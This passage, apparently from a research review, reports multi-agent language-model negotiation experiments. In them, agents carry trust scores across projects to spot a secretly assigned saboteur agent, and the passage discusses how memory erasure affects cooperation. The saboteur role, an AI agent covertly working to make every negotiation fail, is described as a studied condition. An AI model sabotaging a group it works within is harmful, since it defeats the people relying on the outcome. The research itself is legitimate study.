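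An erasure can delete the details of past dealings but leave a summary. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this with five agents who negotiated over 20 projects in a row. Each deal settled five issues with four options each, so there were 1,024 possible deals. A deal needed four of the five votes to pass. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail. After each negotiation, the agents scored how much they trusted each other, and only these scores carried over to the next.

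The agents produced the scores by applying a fixed list of criteria, by choosing their own criteria, or by reporting good and bad observations that a formula turned into a score. By the fifth negotiation in the main setting, the honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in between 82.5% and 100% of their assessments.

Knowing this did not reliably produce agreements. Every project had at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept, and their votes were enough to pass it. The saboteur could block such a deal only if an honest agent also voted against it. Honest agents often did, sometimes to hold out for better terms and sometimes because they assumed the saboteur's opposition was enough to defeat the deal.

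The next table gives agreement rates for Grok-4.1-Fast in the setting with one honest agent told to bargain hard. The scores are based on the agents' own criteria unless labeled otherwise.

| Scores the agents received | Advice on using them | Negotiations ending in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45.5% |
| Their own | No | 45.0% |
| Always 0.5 | Yes | 49.0% |
| Random | Yes | 55.5% |
| Those formed without advice | Yes | 61.5% |
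| Their own | Yes | 68.5% |

Agents with their own scores and explicit advice on using them reached agreement 23 percentage points more often than agents with no scores. Sarker and colleagues found no significant improvement in any condition where agents had scores but no advice. Comparing the second and fifth rows of the table isolates the effect of the advice. Agents in both rows had the same scores, but those in the fifth row also had advice and agreed 16.5 points more often. Adding advice to the formula-based scores raised agreement by 30.5 points, from 35.5% to 66%.

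The random and constant scores show that advice alone was not enough. Agents needed both a useful record and a rule for responding to it. Game theorists usually assume such a rule, since an equilibrium specifies how each player responds to what it knows.

The benefit varied between models. Gemini-2.5-Flash identified the saboteur more reliably than Grok when each used its own criteria, but Gemini's agreement rate rose by at most 16 points. In the setting with two hard bargainers, it did not change significantly under any method. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the reasoning version of GPT-5.4-Mini already agreed more than 94% of the time without scores, so they had little room to improve.

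### How far the results reach

The language-model experiments tested particular models in particular games, and knowing only the model or only the game is not enough to predict what will happen in a new case. Llama-3.3-70B cooperated almost perfectly with 80 remembered rounds in three games and almost never in the fourth. Large models can also stop cooperating, as GPT-OSS-120B, one of the largest in the study, did when its cooperation rate fell from 93% to 7% in the trust game. Many of the models are much weaker than today's best, and newer ones may manage long histories better or be quicker to exploit a partner who forgets.

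Liu and colleagues' agents played only against copies of themselves, which makes it easier for one model's habits to reinforce each other. The mixed groups in CoopEval are closer to a real market but used short histories. To choose how much history to keep, an operator would have to test its own agent with several history lengths, against the kinds of partner the agent is likely to meet.

None of these experiments compared a secret erasure with an announced one, or a scheduled erasure with a random one, although the theory predicts large differences in both cases. Researchers could run both comparisons on language models with the same games and prompts, varying only the timing of the erasure and what the agents know about it.
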